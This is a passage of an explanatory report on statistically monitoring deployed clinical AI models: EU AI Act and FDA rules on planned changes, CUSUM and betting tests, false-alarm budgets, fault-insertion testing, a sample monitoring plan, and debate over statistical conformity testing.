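Planning changes in advance avoids much of this burden. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. A provider could, for instance, plan to retrain every six months on the same input variables, and to release a new version only if its error rate on a fixed test set is at most 12% overall and 20% in any major group. A version that met those limits would probably count as a planned change, but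 it might not if it also used a new laboratory test as an input.

CERRE finds the boundary unclear for many ordinary updates. Routine retraining on the same kind of data can shift performance between demographic groups. A deployer can also change the risk just by adjusting a cut-off through the supplier's settings. CERRE recommends that the Commission publish examples on both sides of the boundary, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. It also notes that, under general EU product guidance, a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

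Anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider, so a hospital that retrains a purchased model on its own records could take on the supplier's duties without intending to. Before retraining the model, the hospital should ask the supplier whether the original assessment covers local retraining.

Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application to market a medical device. The FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. An emergency repair outside the plan may still need a new application, so before applying, a manufacturer should decide which alarms are likely to require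 retraining.

### Automatic and human-approved responses

Waiting for approval can increase the number of errors. If an alarm comes on Friday evening and the responsible committee meets on Tuesday evening, the model makes about 50 errors in the meantime instead of 20. The delay also counts toward the reaction time in the safety engineer's deadline.

Automatic responses avoid the wait, but they also act on false alarms. The one in Han and Qu's forecasting system made some forecasts much worse. The hospital can reasonably automate steps that are easy to reverse and don't alter the model, such as requesting a review. It can approve the switch to manual scoring in advance, so that the charge nurse can order it at any hour. Recalibration and retraining should wait until someone has examined the cause.

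The false-alarm rate determines how far staff can trust either kind of response. Suppose a harmful change occurs once every two years. A daily count with a threshold of ten errors gives about nine false alarms a year at the normal error rate, or 18 for each genuine one, so only about 5% of its alarms would be genuine. That is below the 27% at which manual scoring becomes worthwhile. The CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 420 gives at most about one false alarm a year while the error rate is within the limit, so at least a third of its alarms would be genuine.

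Staff who have investigated 18 false alarms are likely to assume the next one is false too. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue, and it can make a statistically sound monitor ineffective. Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020 because nurses complained about them. Those alerts were warnings about patients, but a monitor that keeps interrupting people for no reason risks the same outcome. Sending its alarms to a small technical team first, rather than to the whole ward, limits how many people learn to ignore them.

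The hospital also needs a rule for ending the response. While nurses score patients by hand, the model can keep making predictions that only the technical team sees. A bettor can use these to test the opposite claim, that the model's error rate is still at least 15%. Each correct prediction multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.90/0.85 = 1.059, and each error multiplies it by 0.10/0.15 = 0.667. The hospital can restore the model when wealth reaches 20, which takes about 275 predictions, or 5.5 days, if the error rate has returned to 10%. If the error rate has stayed at 15% or more, the chance of restoring the model is at most 5%.

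## Checking the monitor and documenting it for a regulator

The hospital should test its monitor before relying on it. The monitor may raise no alarms because it has lost its data feed, or raise so many that staff stop reading them. The examples below use the CUSUM monitor with a threshold of 420, which gives about one false alarm a year at the tolerated error rate.

### Counting false alarms on clean data

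The hospital first tests the monitor by replaying a past year of 18,250 predictions in their original order. Nobody found a fault during that year, and the error rate stayed near 10%. If errors are independent, the monitor should run for centuries at that error rate without a false alarm. Even one alarm in the replay suggests that errors come in clusters or that staff missed a fault.

Null controls, which are runs in which nothing has changed and any alarm is therefore false, help narrow down the cause. The hospital can feed the monitor simulated errors that occur independently 10% of the time. Repeated alarms would point to a mistake in the software. The hospital can also shuffle the real year's data into random order, which removes every pattern in time. If the alarms disappear after shuffling, the order of the errors caused them. Han and Qu used simulated scores in this way to show that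 their monitor's constant alarms were not due to how it was built.

The promised year between false alarms assumes a model with a 15% error rate, so a replay at 10% doesn't check it. To do so, the hospital can turn a random one in 18 of the correct predictions into errors, which raises the rate to 15%. The monitor should then raise about one alarm on average over the year, and four or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The hospital can repeat this with new random changes, but every replay reuses the same year and flu season.

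Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, ran a similar check on an input monitor for a sepsis model. The monitor compares 34 patient measurements with a reference sample from one hospital. The researchers tested it on 100 batches of other patients from that hospital, where any alarm would be false, and 100 batches from a second hospital, where it should raise an alarm. The monitor raised no false alarms, and with 500 patients per batch it detected every batch from the second hospital. The example hospital would need ten days to collect a batch that size.

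A monitor that raises no false alarms in 100 batches could still have a false-alarm rate of about 3% per batch, or roughly one false alarm a year with a batch every ten days. Afdideh and colleagues also drew the batches at random, which removes patterns in time just as shuffling does. The hospital should replay patients in the order they arrived.

### Measuring delay with inserted faults

Next, the hospital adds a fault to the clean records at a known point and counts the predictions until the alarm. For example, turning one in six correct predictions into errors raises the error rate from 10% to 25%. The hospital should repeat this with many starting dates, including some after months of good performance, when a badly designed test becomes slow to raise the alarm.

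The average delay should be about 160 predictions. By a rough calculation, about 6% of the replays should miss the six-day limit that the hospital derived from its safety deadline. The simple daily count with a threshold of 14 misses the limit about as often but gives several times as many false alarms when the error rate is at the tolerated level.

Relabeling predictions tests only the statistics. To test the data pipeline as well, the hospital should introduce faults earlier in it, for example by cutting off the laboratory feed, raising every lactate value by 20% or delaying outcomes by 30 days. It should also test the monitors on a model that never issues a warning. That model's error rate stays at 10%, so CUSUM should not raise an alarm, but a second monitor that tracks the share of deteriorating patients flagged should.

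Afdideh and colleagues' results show why one measure is not enough. In the last of 11 rounds of retraining, they added 25,000 corrupted cases to the sepsis model's data. The share of sepsis cases the model caught fell from 82% to 43%, but its AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so a test that recorded only AUROC would have passed the model.

They caution that getting the intended response to a planted fault verifies the system's decision logic, but not its ability to detect unplanned changes. The hospital's list of faults will contain only failures that someone thought of. Replaying past incidents, such as the week a laboratory changed its analyzer, makes the test depend less on what the team can imagine.

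### How many errors a delay costs

A hospital board can judge a delay more easily as a number of extra errors:

extra errors = delay in predictions × (new error rate − normal error rate)

If the error rate rises from 10% to 25%, the model makes 15 extra wrong predictions per 100. When the model is bad from the start, the basic betting test needs about 136 predictions to reach a wealth of 100, by which time the model has made about 20 extra wrong predictions. Reaching 18,250, the threshold that guarantees an average of a year between false alarms, takes a bettor about 290 predictions, or about 44 extra wrong ones. The CUSUM monitor needs 160 predictions, or 24 extra wrong ones.

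The size of the rise changes the result in a way that may surprise the board.

| Error rate after the change | Extra errors before a CUSUM alarm | Extra errors before a Shewhart chart's alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55 | 160 |
| 25% | 24 | 46 |
| 40% | 15 | 17 |

The smallest rise does the most damage because it goes undetected the longest. A hospital that tests its monitor by inserting only large faults will underestimate the harm that undetected faults can do.

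Most of these errors will not hurt anyone if a second safeguard works. If a nurse's separate check misses 2% of errors, 20 extra errors lead to 0.4 extra cases of harm on average, and 44 lead to 0.9. If nurses trust the model and miss 20% of its errors, the averages rise to 4 and 9.

Each day that staff take to respond after the alarm also adds 7.5 extra errors. If outcomes arrive 30 days late, the wait adds 225, far more than the hospital could avoid by choosing a better test. In that case, speeding up a sample of chart reviews would prevent more errors than tuning the threshold.

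### Checking subgroups

The third test inserts a fault into one group of patients. The hospital-wide monitor probably won't raise an alarm if the error rate rises to 50% for only one patient in ten, so the group needs its own monitor. With five predictions a day, a separate CUSUM would detect a rise to 50% in about six days. A rise to 25% would take 32 days to detect, and all 24 extra errors in that time would fall on a tenth of the patients.

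Predictors that give sets or ranges need the same check, since coverage can be good on average but too low in one group. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) describes calibrating each group on its own past cases as a remedy. This makes the sets larger for some groups and works only for groups specified beforehand.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor search for failing groups and change direction as results come in. A group is failing if it makes up at least 5% of cases and its average score is below a set limit. The auditor picks a suspicious group and bets that the system will do badly on a random case from that group. If no group is failing, these bets can't be expected to make money, whatever order the auditor chooses. A wealth of 20 is therefore strong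 evidence that at least one group is failing.

Passing such an audit is weaker evidence, because the auditor may have missed the cases where the system fails. In simulations with planted failures, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty system. An adaptive auditor did better, both in the simulations and on a real language-model tool that extracted social information from 81 clinical notes. The tool agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor increasingly sampled the categories with low agreement.

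Zhou and colleagues also prove that no test of this kind can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used an agreed number of cases. The hospital should therefore set this number in advance and record who searched and how with any pass result.

### Rehearsing the response

The last acceptance test covers the staff's response to an alarm. The technical team sends a test alarm without warning, preferably on a Friday evening, and records when someone acknowledges it, when someone makes a decision, and when a nurse scores the first patient by hand. The hospital has allowed one day for all three steps. The test may reveal that the charge nurse doesn't know she can order the switch to hand scoring, or that the ward can't find eight extra hours of nursing time a day.

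One rehearsal scenario should leave the hospital with no good model to install. Afdideh and colleagues' system assesses the model in use separately from its proposed replacement, and in the final round both failed. A procedure that relies on installing the update would not cover this case, so the hospital has to show that it can run the ward on manual scores for as long as a repair takes. The rehearsal should also include the return to normal operation.

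### Running 40 monitors at once

A team that looks after ten models and watches four signals on each has 40 monitors. If every one averages a false alarm a year, the team will receive 40 a year, or one about every nine days. Tests that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm have the same problem. With 40 independent tests at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

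The simplest remedy is to divide the total allowance for false alarms equally among the monitors. If the team can accept one false alarm a year across 40 monitors, each may average one every 40 years. This works even when the monitors share patients, because average false-alarm rates add up whether or not the alarms are independent.

The CUSUM monitor's threshold rises from 420 to about 17,000. Detecting a rise to 25% then takes about 270 predictions instead of 160, with about 40 extra errors before detection instead of 24. The monitor would also miss the six-day limit roughly 30% of the time.

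Dividing the allowance unequally limits the delay for the most important monitor. Suppose the monitor for the deterioration model's error rate gets half the allowance, or one false alarm every two years. Its threshold only has to double, which adds about 20 predictions to the delay. The other 39 monitors share the remaining half, so each may average one false alarm in 78 years. They will be slower, which may be acceptable for a signal such as the average age of patients.

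If the tests have a lifetime guarantee, the team could keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% in two ways. It could allow each of the 40 tests a 0.125% chance of a false alarm, which raises the wealth each test needs from 20 to 800. Or it could average the 40 wealths and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. If every bet is fair given everything the team has seen, the average is also the wealth of a fair game. One test at 800 is enough to trigger this alarm, so it is never later than separate thresholds. It can be earlier, because four tests at 200 also trigger it. The team then has to look at the individual wealths to see which tests the evidence came from.

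A single real fault can also set off many alarms. A broken laboratory feed, for example, may trigger monitors of inputs, scores and errors on several models within hours. The team should group alarms that arrive together into one incident so that it doesn't investigate the same fault repeatedly.

### A one-page monitoring plan

The sample plan below assumes that the hospital built the model and so has the duties of both provider and deployer. If the hospital had bought the model, the supplier would write the plan and put the hospital's part in the instructions for use.

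| Entry | Sample text | Duty it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of wrong yes-or-no predictions for adult inpatients, scored against deterioration within 24 hours | Article 15, consistent performance |
| Tolerated rate | 15%; normal rate 10% | Article 9, thresholds defined beforehand; Article 13, declared accuracy |
| Test | CUSUM with a bet of 0.784, updated after every outcome | Article 72, systematic analysis of performance |
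| Threshold | 420, for about one false alarm a year at 15% and an average delay of 160 predictions at 25% | Article 72, monitoring in proportion to risk |
| Log | Inputs, prediction, model version, outcome, CUSUM value and alarms, kept for two years | Article 12, automatic records |
| Owner | Named patient-safety lead and deputy, both with authority to suspend the model | Article 14, human oversight; Article 26, competent staff |
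| Response time | Acknowledge within 4 hours; decide on manual scoring within 24 hours | Article 26(5), suspension and notice; Article 20, investigation of causes |
| Review date | Every six months and after any change to the model | Article 9, review throughout the lifecycle |

The hospital should attach the acceptance results, so that an inspector can compare the promised delay with the measured one. It should also add monitors for the quantities this one can't cover, such as the share of deteriorating patients flagged and the error rates of major groups. Adding them means dividing the false-alarm allowance again, so the threshold of 420 applies only while this monitor runs alone.

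The log deserves the most care because nobody can reconstruct it later. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard record called MedLog, with nine fields for each use of a model: header, model, user, target, inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The system opens the record when the model starts and adds outcomes as they arrive, so the log includes predictions that fail halfway and shows which outcomes are missing.

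### The Spanish guide

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, developed a non-binding guide to post-market monitoring with companies in the country's pilot program for the AI Act. The guide recommends a system for capturing indicators, a store for them, automatic alerts, and a screen where supervisors can examine the data. The monitoring plan should list each indicator's source, normal scale and associated risk, and each task's frequency and responsible person.

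Some of the advice goes beyond the sample plan. AESIA advises training staff on examples of abnormal behavior and drafting an incident report in advance. In its example of a system that recommends employees for promotion, it suggests using the old manual procedure on a control sample to judge the system's decisions and avoid retraining it on its own choices. It also acknowledges that error rates often can't be known in real time and belong in periodic reviews.

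AESIA does not specify a statistical test, a false-alarm allowance, a target for detection delay or a time limit for responding to an alert. Its example gives a measured error rate of 3% and an acceptable range of 0% to 10%, but AESIA does not state how many predictions the rate is based on. Suppose the hospital set an acceptable range of 0% to 15% and checked the error rate daily, over 50 predictions. Eight or more errors would exceed the limit, and this would happen on about one day in eight even if the model was running at its normal error rate of 10%. If the hospital checked monthly against the same range, false alarms would almost disappear, but staff might wait weeks to learn of a real failure.

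Sample size matters for trends too. AESIA describes accuracy falling from 99.8% to 99.6% to 99.2% over three successive tests, a decline that it says a supervisor should notice before accuracy reaches the minimum of 98%. If each test had 500 cases, those figures would mean one, two and four errors, which could easily happen by chance.

The plan also needs exact definitions, because a provider could meet an accuracy target under one definition and miss it under another. In one of AESIA's examples, "96% accuracy" means that 96 of every 100 employees recommended for promotion deserved it, but the indicator list defines accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct.

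### What organizations do in practice

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Someone may still monitor a tool that has no plan, but an outsider would find that monitoring hard to check.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of the obstacles. NIST, the US standards institute, published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended respectively by 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. Two reviewers sorted participants' statements into six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations,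 human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

Participants described a lack of trusted standards and of agreed thresholds for triggering a review. High-quality outcome data were often missing, and logs were scattered across systems. Some said it was unclear what an organization should do after detecting an anomaly. Participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor, and how often. Cost and a shortage of qualified staff were also barriers, and several participants saw little commercial reward for monitoring or reporting incidents.

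These findings match the gaps in the Spanish guide, but they are a record of opinions. Rao and colleagues did not measure how many organizations monitor their systems or how quickly they detect failures. They also focused on generative AI, although problems such as outcomes that arrive late apply equally to a hospital's risk score.

Noori and colleagues logged the live use of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care, at the University Hospital of Bern. They collected 223,840 records from 212 patients over 114 days. Clinicians had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and 16.5% of all logged alarms came in the first hour. The early alarm rate was about the same for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable. The hospital then stopped sending physicians alerts during that hour.

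The log also revealed a fault that clinicians could not see. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell as their last laboratory results grew older. A patient could therefore look safer because nobody had taken a recent blood sample. That hospital could sensibly add an alarm on the age of laboratory results to its monitoring.

People made both discoveries by analyzing the log, the first after complaints from the ward. The discoveries show that complete records are useful, but not how a sequential test with a declared error limit performs in a hospital. The decision to suppress alerts also needs monitoring, because a patient who deteriorates in the first hour now depends on the staff already at the bedside.

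Rare outcomes make such monitoring slow. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a three-month live trial with 2,625 patients, of whom 86 deteriorated. The model's amber alert caught 20% of these deteriorations, and 45% of the alerts were correct. With only 86 events, the true share caught could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, so a fall of one third in that share could easily go unnoticed in three months of data.

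Device makers argue that their existing procedures are suitable. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the trade association AdvaMed and others told the FDA to rely on existing quality systems, which cover complaints, user feedback and faulty products. The American Hospital Association asked for better adverse-event reports, because the only categories on the current form are malfunction, injury and death. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse-event reports on AI devices. The review concluded that the reporting system can't capture drift because drift is not an adverse event.

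Existing quality systems could include a statistical monitor, so the makers may be right that no separate framework is needed. But complaints alone are a poor substitute for a monitor, because individual clinicians can't see a rise in the hospital-wide error rate.

### Should statistical testing decide conformity?

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argued that the draft AI Act demanded a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. They wanted statistical testing to be the mandatory core of every conformity assessment, with three elements:

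1. A description of the intended use that is precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it.
2. Minimum performance levels derived from the risks of that use.
3. A test on independent random cases that had no influence on the model or its developers.

They mainly argue that nobody can predict how a large trained model will behave by reading its code or inspecting its training data. A representative training set doesn't guarantee a fair model, for example, so an assessor has to measure fairness on the finished model. They also reject permanent test sets for certification, because knowledge of the cases would eventually leak into training.

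The test itself may not need many cases. If the model's true error rate at the hospital is 10%, a test on about 380 random cases would have a 90% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that the rate is below 15%. That is about eight days of predictions. Testing against a much stricter limit, or testing many groups separately, would require far more cases.

Nessler and colleagues concede that random testing doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, and that differences between test conditions and actual conditions remain an unsolved problem for certification. They treat human oversight and logging as important but secondary. One of them, Doms, works for the certification company TÜV Austria, which gives him a professional interest in testing, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

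The strongest objection is that many of the Act's duties do not concern the model's error rate. A hospital can prove that its model is wrong only 10% of the time and still have no one with the authority to switch it off. A bank can have an accurate credit model and still refuse to explain a rejection. An inspector finds these failures by reading records and questioning people. A single unexplained rejection can breach a person's rights, even if the bank explained all the others.

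The European standards bodies take this broader view. The draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), allows providers to verify how they handle risks to fundamental rights by consulting affected people, asking independent experts or testing under real conditions. It also states that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. On the statistical side, Bellotti and Zhao's summary of AI risks is compatible with this view, since it lists no remedy from conformal prediction for biased predictions, misaligned objectives, or security and privacy.

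Some of these duties can still be measured in part. A hospital can plant wrong predictions in a training exercise and count how many its overseers catch, and a bank can measure how often applicants receive an explanation on time. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model, which shows how a statistical test can reveal that a safeguard that seems convincing does not work.

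Nessler and colleagues are right about accuracy and consistent performance. A provider that claims an error rate below 15% should have to support the claim with a valid test, and documentation should not make up for failing it. Their case is much weaker for conformity as a whole. An assessor who treated the duties other than testing as secondary could approve a model that performs well on average, even if the organization using it cannot stop it, explain its decisions or investigate its failures.
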